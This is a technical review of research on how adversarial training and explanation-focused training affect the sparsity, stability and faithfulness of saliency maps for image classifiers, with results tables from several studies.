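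| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gini (higher is sparser) | ROS (lower is more stable) | ROAD (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
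| | adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68, but stability as measured by ROS worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. Both measures moved in the same directions on the other two datasets, and also for Integrated Gradients. Under random noise, however, the robust networks' maps were more stable than the ordinary networks' on all three datasets. Whether adversarial training appears to improve stability therefore depends on the measure used. The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robust networks, because that network was trained against a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and kept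 just 12.2% accuracy under attack.

Part of the disagreement may come from how ROS is calculated. Halving all of a network's class scores would leave its predictions and the pattern of its map unchanged, but it would halve the denominator and double ROS. Adversarial training discourages changes in the class scores when the input changes slightly, so it can raise ROS even if the maps change no more than before. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so a faint pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a strong one that doubles, and sparse maps contain many faint pixels. The reported scores do not separate these effects from a real loss of stability.

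### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues motivate their third training method with a bound on how fast a map can change. They take a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w·x) times w, so when the input moves from x to x′ the map keeps its direction and only its length changes, by the change in the slope H′. That change is at most the largest curvature of H times the distance that w·x has moved, and w·x cannot move further than ‖w‖ times ‖x′ − x‖. Together these give

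$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\;\le\;\Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

A map is therefore stable if the activation has low curvature and the weights are small. For Integrated Gradients, the bound has another term for the slope of H, and the curvature term grows with the distance between the image and the baseline. Real image networks have many layers and usually use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly. The bound also limits the change in the map relative to the change in the input, whereas ROS measures it relative to the change in the output.

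The smoothing block acts on a feature map A, a stack of grids that an early layer passes to the next. It blurs each grid with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred grids with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

Blurring is meant to damp sharp local fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. The block also passes the unblurred map through, which preserves fine detail but means the block cannot guarantee a smoother gradient.

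The effect of smoothing varied with the dataset. For plain gradients, it recovered about two thirds of the lost output stability on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10, where ROS went from 2.55 to 2.54. The position of the smoothing block also mattered. On CIFAR-10, placing it after the network's second or third stage left ROS 0.23 or 0.24 above the ordinary network's, slightly worse than the 0.22 of adversarial training with no block. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives two values for the smoothed network, 4.36 and 4.16, one above and one below the ordinary network's 4.25.

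Other filters gave different results. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the plain gradient's ROS to 10.01, better than with ordinary training, but raised that of Integrated Gradients to 11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone. Local smoothing can remove the apparent trade-off or make it worse, depending on the filter and the attribution method. The study did not test the filters with ordinary training, so it does not show whether smoothing helps without adversarial training.

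Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain-gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification. They did not know which network had produced each map.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
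|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06 to trust. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarially trained network's, and 15% the ordinary network's. Some described the unsmoothed robust maps as sharper but incomplete.

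The ratings measure what people thought of the maps. The study did not test whether the maps helped anyone predict the network's behaviour or notice its mistakes. The maps led people to trust the two robust networks more than the ordinary one, even though the robust networks made about twice as many errors on both datasets (19.5% against 9.1% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10).

### Do cleaner maps show what the network uses?

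In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved faithfulness, measured by ROAD score, much less than it improved sparsity. The plain gradient's score fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, rose by 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and did not change on ImageNette. The score for Integrated Gradients rose by 0.07 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

Robust networks had a much larger advantage in a different test. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the bottom-pixel network from that of the top-pixel network. The difference, called DiffROAR, is positive if the highly ranked pixels carry more information about the label,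 and about zero for a random ranking.

For residual networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better predictors than those with the largest. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradients of an ordinarily trained network without convolutions ranked pixels no better than chance, though a similar network had positive scores on photographs of house numbers. Networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks had positive scores on all four datasets. In three other convolutional architectures, with k at 20%, ordinary training gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while ℓ∞ training with a budget of 6/255 gave about 15.

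DiffROAR assumes that a new network trained on masked images learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. The new network may find information that the original ignored, or learn from the pattern of the mask. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent. Robust residual networks still did better than ordinary ones, but among networks without convolutions, both robust and ordinary ones passed the test.

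Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew what part of each image the networks had to use. One half of the image, randomly the top or the bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class. The other half contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked out the pattern. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

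The cause appears to be feature leakage, the paper's term for when the map for one image also highlights places where other images have their useful features. When the team always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit. The paper also proves that leakage can occur in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, using a simplified dataset in which the signal appears in one of several positions. Training can converge to a classifier whose gradient is equally large at all of these positions. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods also showed leakage on ordinary networks, but not on robust ones.

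Leakage makes a gradient misleading as an explanation of one decision, though the gradient may still describe the network correctly. If a network checks both halves of an image for digits, drawing strokes over the pattern would change its score, and the gradient reflects that sensitivity. This is why Ilyas and colleagues could treat noisy maps of ordinary networks as faithful. Those maps show what could change the prediction, whereas most users want to know what produced it. On BlockMNIST, adversarial training brought the two closer together.

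In 2019, Kim and colleagues used a similar retraining test on CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks at many budgets, then either removed the pixels that the gradient ranked highest (ROAR) or kept those pixels and removed the rest (KAR). If the ranking is good, the retrained network loses much accuracy under ROAR and little under KAR. The scores rose with the training budget and fell almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images rose. The exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR.

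For the same gain in attribution score, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost less accuracy than ℓ∞-trained ones under ROAR, but more under KAR. Kim and colleagues infer that ℓ2 training is better at bringing out important pixels and ℓ∞ training at identifying unimportant ones, which fits the sparse gradients that ℓ∞ training produces. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gave higher scores than the gradient alone, so a better attribution method can provide some of the improvement without any loss of accuracy.

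### Training on the explanation itself

Adversarial training improves saliency maps as a side effect. Several other methods include the explanation in the training objective, which raises the question of whether training a network to give good explanations also makes it robust.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a technique from 1992 that penalises large input gradients. For each example it minimises

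$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2^2$$

where L is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in unusual typefaces, the penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. The gradients also looked smoother, but Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about their interpretability.

In a pilot study, 11 people looked at adversarial examples. They identified the digit as the class the attacker wanted in 2.0% of cases when the attack had targeted an ordinary network, and in 16.4% when it had targeted a penalised network. Some of these attacks had changed the digit so much that the network's answer was reasonable.

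The attacks were too weak to establish robustness. Most of the accuracy tests used a single gradient step, and Ross and Doshi-Velez note that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attackers with access to the network itself. Their comparison with distillation shows that such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. Distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, left gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The attack then changed nothing, but examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled one.

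A later study put a close relative of the gradient penalty to a harder test. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, used PGD with 40 steps and three random restarts. They also tried a method of their own, which trains a network's gradient g(x) for the correct class to point in the same direction as a target map I(x):

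$$L(x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(g(x),I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|g(x)\|$$

The last term keeps the gradient small. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, and in most versions SmoothGrad averaged out some of their noise. The table compares networks with the same architecture under an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
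| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | 78.9 | 11.2 |
| Matching a robust network's maps | 79.0 | 18.8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 76.0 | 38.4 |

Penalising gradients gave some real robustness, but less than a third of what adversarial training achieved at a similar accuracy. Matching maps did better than the penalty. With a weaker teacher, matching gave 14.3% robust accuracy, but shuffling the pixels of the target maps reduced this to 1.9%, which shows that the content of the maps mattered. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network did no better than the shuffled ones. However, the useful maps all came from a network that was already robust, so they may have passed on information about which features are robust, and their readability may not have mattered. Noack and colleagues do not offer map matching as a practical defence because it needs a robust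 network to begin with.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, took the target from the object in the picture. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much each should draw on the others. Chefer and colleagues observed that such networks often relied on the background, calling a lemon a golf ball because it lay on grass. They fine-tuned trained networks on 1,500 images, each with a mask S marking the object, using the loss

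$$0.8\left[\,2\,\text{MSE}(R\odot\bar S,\,0)+0.3\,\text{MSE}(R\odot S,\,1)\right]+0.2\,\text{CE}(M(x),\hat y)$$

R is the network's relevance map, computed from gradients and attention, and S̄ marks the background. The first term pushes relevance in the background towards 0, and the second pushes relevance on the object towards 1. The last term, a cross-entropy, increases the network's confidence in ŷ, the class it already predicts. Without this term, the maps came to resemble the masks, but accuracy collapsed.

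After relevance training, accuracy averaged over seven networks fell by 0.8 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and in unusual settings. Masks drawn by another network worked about as well as masks drawn by people. The relevance maps also matched the objects better, but this is poor evidence of faithfulness because the networks were trained directly for it. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the networks came to rely less on the background. The gains are in robustness to distribution shift. The main experiments include no attacks within a perturbation budget, so they don't show whether relevance training protects against adversarial examples.

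Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, combined explanations with adversarial training in a repeating loop. After ordinary training, LIME scores the features of the training images. The procedure flags a feature as spurious if it has a high score that a reference network does not support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly. It then masks the flagged features, retrains the network, and starts again with new LIME scores. The retraining loss is

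$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

with L_task the usual loss, L_adv the loss on images attacked with a single gradient step, and L_reg the average squared gradient on the flagged features.

On CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about a third of the common 8/255), accuracy rose from 44.06% for the baseline to 71.41%. Under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.03, close to the common one, it rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. Wang and colleagues do not compare the loop with adversarial training alone, so LIME's contribution is unknown. They also report no numerical measure of explanation quality and support their claim of better explanations only with example pictures.

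The paper's results show why a single-step attack is not enough to test robustness. On images with artificial fog, at a budget of 0.03, the refined network had 57.48% accuracy under the single-step attack and 2.01% under PGD. The paper's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It leaves the flagged features out of the calculation because their gradients are small, but an attacker can still change them, and small effects over many pixels add up.

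### How large should the budget be?

How strongly adversarial training affects explanations depends on the perturbation budget ε. Shah and colleagues found that a larger budget increased DiffROAR at every k on all four datasets, and the scores Kim and colleagues reported also rose with the budget in nearly every setting. Neither study found a budget beyond which explanations stopped improving.

However, these scores do not fall when the explained network makes more mistakes. The retraining tests measure the accuracy of new networks trained on masked images. Bhusal and colleagues tried only one budget per dataset and scored only images that all their networks got right. A score can therefore rise while the network becomes less worth explaining. In the extreme case, a network that ignored its input would resist every attack and have nothing to explain. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw a partial version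 of this when too strong a gradient penalty made accuracy equal on clean and attacked images.

Srinivas and colleagues found that maps look most natural at an intermediate level of robustness. Beyond that level, a map's ranking of pixels may keep improving even as the map looks less natural. The best budget for a map that people can read may therefore be smaller than the best budget for one that ranks pixels well.

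Small perturbation budgets already bring much of the benefit. Lunk and colleagues found that they produce sparser maps. Shah and colleagues found that, on house numbers with an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, a network retrained on the top 5% of pixels was about 40 percentage points more accurate than one retrained on the bottom 5%.

Accuracy falls further at larger adversarial training budgets. In Noack and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 95.0% accuracy, ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 80/255 gave 90.3%, and a budget of 320/255 gave 76.0%. A developer who studies a network to learn which features are robust might accept the 19-point loss. Someone who needs an explanation of the most accurate prediction available has less reason to, because the clearer map describes a different network that misclassifies almost a quarter of the images.

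## Are explanations stable when predictions are?

An attacker can change the explanation of a network's prediction without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) first demonstrated this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, where imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map considerably but left the predicted class the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can even choose the new map. In one case, the map spelled out a message that the explanation was manipulated, while the network's probabilities for all classes stayed about the same.

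This is possible because a prediction depends on the height of the network's output, while a gradient map depends on its slope. A function can change slope sharply without changing much in height. Take a score that depends on two features:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\,\sin(200\,x_2)$$

At x₂ = 0, the slopes are 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so the map ranks the second feature higher. Raising x₂ by about 0.008 increases the score by only 0.01 but reduces the second feature's slope to 0, so the map then assigns that feature no importance.

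Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point, which gives the explanation map, is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output fixed must move along this surface. The gradient's direction stays the same if the surface is flat but changes if it bends. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the map can change by at most an amount proportional to the surface's curvature and to the distance moved along it. Bhusal and colleagues' bound for one-layer models also depends on curvature. ReLU units make the surface bend abruptly wherever a unit switches on, so one defence replaces them with softplus units, which have nearly the same shape but a rounded corner.

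### The argument from curvature

Many researchers have assumed that a network with robust predictions will also have robust explanations. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, and the slopes of a flatter surface should change more slowly, which would make the explanations harder to alter. Several studies found some evidence for a link, in that networks trained to withstand attacks on their explanations also better resisted attacks on their predictions.

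The argument has a gap, because a score that changes little can still have high curvature. In the two-feature example, the sine term moves the score by at most 0.02, so it cannot overturn a prediction with a larger margin, but it can reverse the map's ranking of the features. Conversely, a linear classifier has the same weights at every input, so changing the input cannot alter its gradient map, but a small ℓ∞ attack can still overturn its predictions. Robust predictions therefore do not guarantee robust explanations, or vice versa, and whether they occur together depends on what training does in practice.

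Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested this by training networks of increasing robustness on CIFAR-10. They used TRADES, which minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the network's class probabilities shift when an attack changes the image x to x_adv. A larger α penalises that shift more heavily.

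To test the explanations, the team formed 22,350 pairs from 150 images. For each pair, an attack changed the first image slightly so that its map would resemble the second image's map. The team measured explanation robustness by the squared distance between the two maps after the attack, so a larger distance means a less successful attack. The table gives the distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of the starting distance that the attack removed.

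| α | Robust accuracy (%) | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38 |

Chen, Huang and colleagues could not attribute the better explanation robustness to better classification robustness. The final distance between maps rose with robust accuracy, which seems to support the common assumption. But the maps of the more robust networks were already further apart before the attack, and the attack reduced the distance by more (7.1 units at α = 10 against 4.2 at α = 0). Adding random noise to the images also changed the distance between maps about equally at every α, so the surface had not become flatter for explanations.

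The starting distance probably reflects how concentrated the maps are. Suppose two maps have no pixels in common and each divides a total score of 1 equally among its pixels. The squared distance between them is 2 if each uses one pixel and 0.02 if each uses 100. Adversarial training tends to produce sparser maps, so it can raise this measure without making any map harder to change.

### Separating the two kinds of robustness

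The same team then tried to change explanation robustness while leaving classification robustness alone. Their method, SEP, adds a term to adversarial training:

$$\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|_2^2$$

Here, I is the map and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises maps that change under noise, which flattens the surface for explanations, and a negative λ rewards such changes and sharpens it. The table shows results for ResNet18 with maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input.

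| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Distance before attack | Distance after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 81.3 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| | adversarial | 67.2 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 21.9 |
| | adversarial, flattened | 66.7 | 29.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| | adversarial, sharpened | 39.2 | 29.3 | 70.2 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 41.2 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| | adversarial | 36.1 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 22.6 |
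| | adversarial, flattened | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 12.7 |
| | adversarial, sharpened | 34.8 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 24.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the three adversarially trained networks had nearly the same robust accuracy, but their final distances ranged from 8.0 to 36.3. The pattern was similar on MNIST and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and with several other attribution methods. Flattening the surface lowered the final distance, although the paper's conclusion calls it an improvement. Flattened networks spread their maps over more pixels, so the maps of different images were more alike from the start.

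Fashion-MNIST does not fit this pattern, because classification robustness did not stay constant. A small convolutional network's robust accuracy was 74.0% after adversarial training and 86.8% with flattening. Both figures exceed the networks' accuracy on unaltered images (62.9% and 69.9%). An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so the attack must have missed many harmful changes.

How much the two kinds of robustness differ depends on the measure. The study's main results cover two of its four architectures on five datasets. In all ten cases, adversarial training left a larger final distance between maps than ordinary training did, and in nine of them the attack also removed a smaller share of the starting distance. Measured by that share, adversarial training made maps harder to move, by an amount that varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 61% to 32%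 for ResNet18, but only from 39% to 34% for the small convolutional network. Flattening and sharpening barely changed the share for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, so there they mainly changed how far apart the maps began. For the small convolutional network, flattening also lowered the share, from 34% to 27%.

### Attacks on Grad-CAM

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer benefit in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. They first trained three ResNet20 networks normally on CIFAR-10 and attacked their Grad-CAM maps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One attack tried to turn each map into a square without changing the prediction. The fooling rate is the share of maps that ended up close enough to the square, using a threshold based on the judgements of seven people.

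The study compared three standard forms of adversarial training, which consider only predictions, with versions that also penalise changes in the explanation. The standard forms were PGD training, TRADES and MART (a variant that treats misclassified images differently). It also included RAR, an earlier method that trains on attacked explanations, and ATEX and CRC, which stabilise explanations using altered images that are not worst cases. The explanation-aware versions and RAR were trained on the same kind of attack that the fooling rate in the table measures. Robust accuracy in the table means accuracy under ordinary attacks on predictions.

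| Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 4.9 | 99.8 |
| PGD | 76.1 | 45.5 | 0.3 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| MART | 74.6 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| Explanation-aware PGD | 71.0 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Explanation-aware TRADES | 88.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| Explanation-aware MART | 83.5 | 21.7 | 69.2 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 8.5 | 98.3 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 10.6 | 30.8 |
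| CRC | 77.2 | 9.9 | 38.4 |

Standard adversarial training almost eliminated the attack, although the training included no attacks on explanations. It also worked when the attacker only tried to change the map as much as possible. The average squared change was 0.329 for the ordinary networks and between 0.017 and 0.023 for networks trained with the three standard methods. However, these methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 17 percentage points.

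Most explanation-aware versions did worse and needed much more computation. One pass through the training data took about 600 seconds, compared with about 90 to 100 seconds for standard adversarial training, because attacks on explanations need more steps to converge and each step must also compute the explanation. Tuning may partly explain the poor performance, since the search for good training settings failed for most of these versions when the attack preserved predictions.

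Explanation-aware TRADES, the exception, reduced the fooling rate to 0.2% and kept 88.1% accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 9.6%. In these experiments, robust predictions were enough to protect the explanation maps, but the maps could also resist manipulation when the network's predictions were easy to attack.

Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why standard adversarial training works so well here. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, so a network whose late layers react little to small changes will have steady maps even if its pixel-level gradients still vary. The study covers only Grad-CAM, one dataset and one small architecture, so its result may not extend to the gradient maps that Chen, Huang and colleagues attacked.

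### Keeping the most important features on top

People usually look only at the few highest-ranked features in an explanation, and a distance between whole maps can miss changes in these features. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two altered explanation maps of the same image. The map closer to the original in ℓ2 distance shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original, while the other shared 92%.

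Their training method, R2ET, protects the ranking directly. If I_i is the importance of feature i, and the k most important features come first, it minimises

$$L-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\big(I_i(x)-I_j(x)\big)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2$$

where L is the usual loss. The second term widens the gaps between the top k features and the rest. The third penalises H, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The reason for using both terms comes from a guarantee that no pair of features changes order as long as

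$$\|\delta\|_2\le\min_{i,j}\frac{I_i(x)-I_j(x)}{\max_{x'}\|\nabla I_i(x')-\nabla I_j(x')\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between two features, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that gap can change near x. In the two-feature example at the start of this section, the gap is 1 and the rate is at most 400, so no change smaller than 0.0025 can reverse the ranking. Reversing it takes a change of about 0.005.

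The experiments measured the percentage of top-ranked features that stayed top-ranked when an attack tried to change the ranking. R2ET raised this overlap from 59.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 66.5% to 75.0% on CIFAR-10. Penalising curvature alone did about as well (85.2% on MNIST and 77.1% on CIFAR-10). On Bank, a tabular dataset with 18 features, the curvature penalty reduced the overlap from 83.0% to 78.4%, while widening the gaps between feature importance scores without the penalty raised it to 100%.

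Curvature explains the stability of explanations better for images than for small tabular datasets. On the COMPAS data, which have 16 features, the number of steps an attacker needed to change the feature ranking had a correlation of only 0.06 with curvature. Its correlation with ranking thickness, the average gap in importance between the top features and the others along the path to an altered input, was 0.89. Some of that correlation is expected, because thickness was measured using inputs altered by attacks.

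Adversarial training produced less overlap than ordinary training in this comparison, at 56.0% on MNIST and 61.6% on CIFAR-10. However, Chen, Guo and colleagues used a version that saves compute by taking a single attack step, so the result is weak evidence about the stronger training in the Karlsruhe study.

An earlier version of the paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), also plotted accuracy against explanation robustness. On each of three datasets, at least one form of R2ET was on the Pareto frontier of the methods tested. On MNIST, these forms lost less than 2% of AUC and gained 20% to 40% in overlap compared with other methods on the frontier. The table shows results for the other two datasets, ADHD and BP, in which networks compare pairs of brain graphs. The R2ET-mm variant widens only the narrowest gaps.

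| Training | ADHD: AUC | ADHD: overlap (%) | BP: AUC | BP: overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 45.5 | 0.681 | 69.4 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.762 | 58.2 | 0.658 | 75.0 |
| R2ET-mm | 0.759 | 58.8 | 0.689 | 73.8 |
| R2ET | 0.717 | 71.6 | 0.683 | 71.5 |

The paper's figures only partly support its reading of the ADHD result as a sign that a model can be precise and have robust explanations at the same time. On ADHD, the first 13-point gain in overlap lowered AUC by less than 0.01, but the next 13 points lowered it by about 0.04. On BP, R2ET-mm did better than ordinary training on both measures, though the difference in AUC is small. The trade-off between accuracy and stable explanations thus depends on the data and on how much stability a developer wants.

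### Stable maps that explain nothing

Hahnemann and colleagues point out that training for stability can reward a network that produces the same worthless map for every image. RAR, for example, penalises the difference between a network's maps before and after an attack, and a constant map reduces that penalty to zero. The same network would get the worst possible score on the measure used by Chen, Huang and colleagues, because the distance between any two of its maps would be zero. Two reasonable definitions of explanation robustness can therefore produce opposite ratings for the same network.

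Hahnemann and colleagues checked for such failures by comparing each defended network's maps of unaltered images with the original network's maps. The average squared difference was 0.036 to 0.047 for the three standard forms of adversarial training and 0.108 for CRC. Adversarial training therefore did not make the maps stable by replacing them with a single fixed map.

A map's similarity to the original does not show that it is faithful. Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so a faithful map of the new network may have to differ from the old one. When the attack in the Karlsruhe study tried to change both the prediction and the map, it cut the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks from 76.1% to 35.1%, but the maps changed by only 0.019 on average. A map that stays almost the same when the prediction changes may show which parts of the input the network used, but it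 does little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

An unstable map can still be faithful. In the two-feature example, the gradient correctly describes the function both before and after the change, and the map varies because the function's slope does. Averaging the map over nearby inputs would hide this variation, whereas training a smoother network reduces it.

The most stable explanations do not always score best on tests of faithfulness. The 2022 version of the R2ET paper measured what share of the top-ranked features had to be removed before the prediction changed, and counted a smaller share as more faithful. On MNIST, the network trained with a curvature penalty was both more stable (85.2% overlap against 62.9%) and more faithful (23% of features removed against 38%) than the one with softplus units. On Bank, the softplus network was more stable (95.4%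 against 78.4%) but less faithful on this measure (35% of features removed against 18%). The softplus network did better on a second Bank test, which measured how much the prediction changed as top features were removed.

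## How much depends on the architecture?

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the effect of robust training depends on a network's design. It compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. All five are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and the newest design dates from 2018. The study also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes clean and attacked images, for a total of 12 networks.

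The team used nine attribution methods. Three are gradient-based: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. Two, Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, use the last convolutional layer. The other four change the image and measure how the output changes. Two of these are LIME and RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the class score. The other two, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation, search for a small region that lowers the score when blurred.

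Four measures graded the maps:

- In the Pointing Game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the high-scoring part of the map. The map passes if the area shared by the two boxes is more than half of the area they cover together.
- Deletion blanks out pixels from the highest-ranked down and plots the probability of the class. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better.
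- Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

The first two assume that the network recognises the object from the object's own pixels, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the background would fail both.

On 2,000 images that both versions of each architecture classified correctly, gradient-based maps from the robust networks scored significantly better on the two localisation measures (p < 0.003). CAM-based and perturbation-based maps showed no significant difference. The table gives the percentage of maps that passed the Pointing Game.

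| Architecture | Gradient: ordinary | Gradient: robust | Integrated Gradients: ordinary | Integrated Gradients: robust | Grad-CAM: ordinary | Grad-CAM: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.5 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 76.4 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.2 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
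| ResNet-50 | 64.5 | 86.2 | 72.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The benefit of robust training varied widely with architecture. For the plain gradient, it was about 3 points on AlexNet and 22 on ResNet-50. The two architectures whose gradients scored worst under ordinary training gained the most, and the robust versions of all five ended up within about 6 points of one another. The direction of the effect also changed in one case, Integrated Gradients, where robust training lowered the localisation score from 43.9% to 36.7% on AlexNet but raised it from 40.6% to 51.4% on ResNet-50.

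Perturbation-based maps showed no overall difference between robust and ordinary networks, partly because pooling the methods cancels much of their opposite responses to robust training. In weakly supervised localisation, robust training improved RISE by 4 to 18 points on all five architectures, but worsened both methods that search for a region to blur on all five. The settings may also have contributed, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned these methods separately for each network and ended up with coarser RISE masks for the robust ones. On a second set of images, which included misclassified ones, ordinary networks did better with perturbation-based maps.

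### Insertion, Deletion and confidence

The results on the other two measures were much simpler, but they contradicted each other. With all three groups of methods, robust networks did better under Deletion and ordinary networks did better under Insertion.

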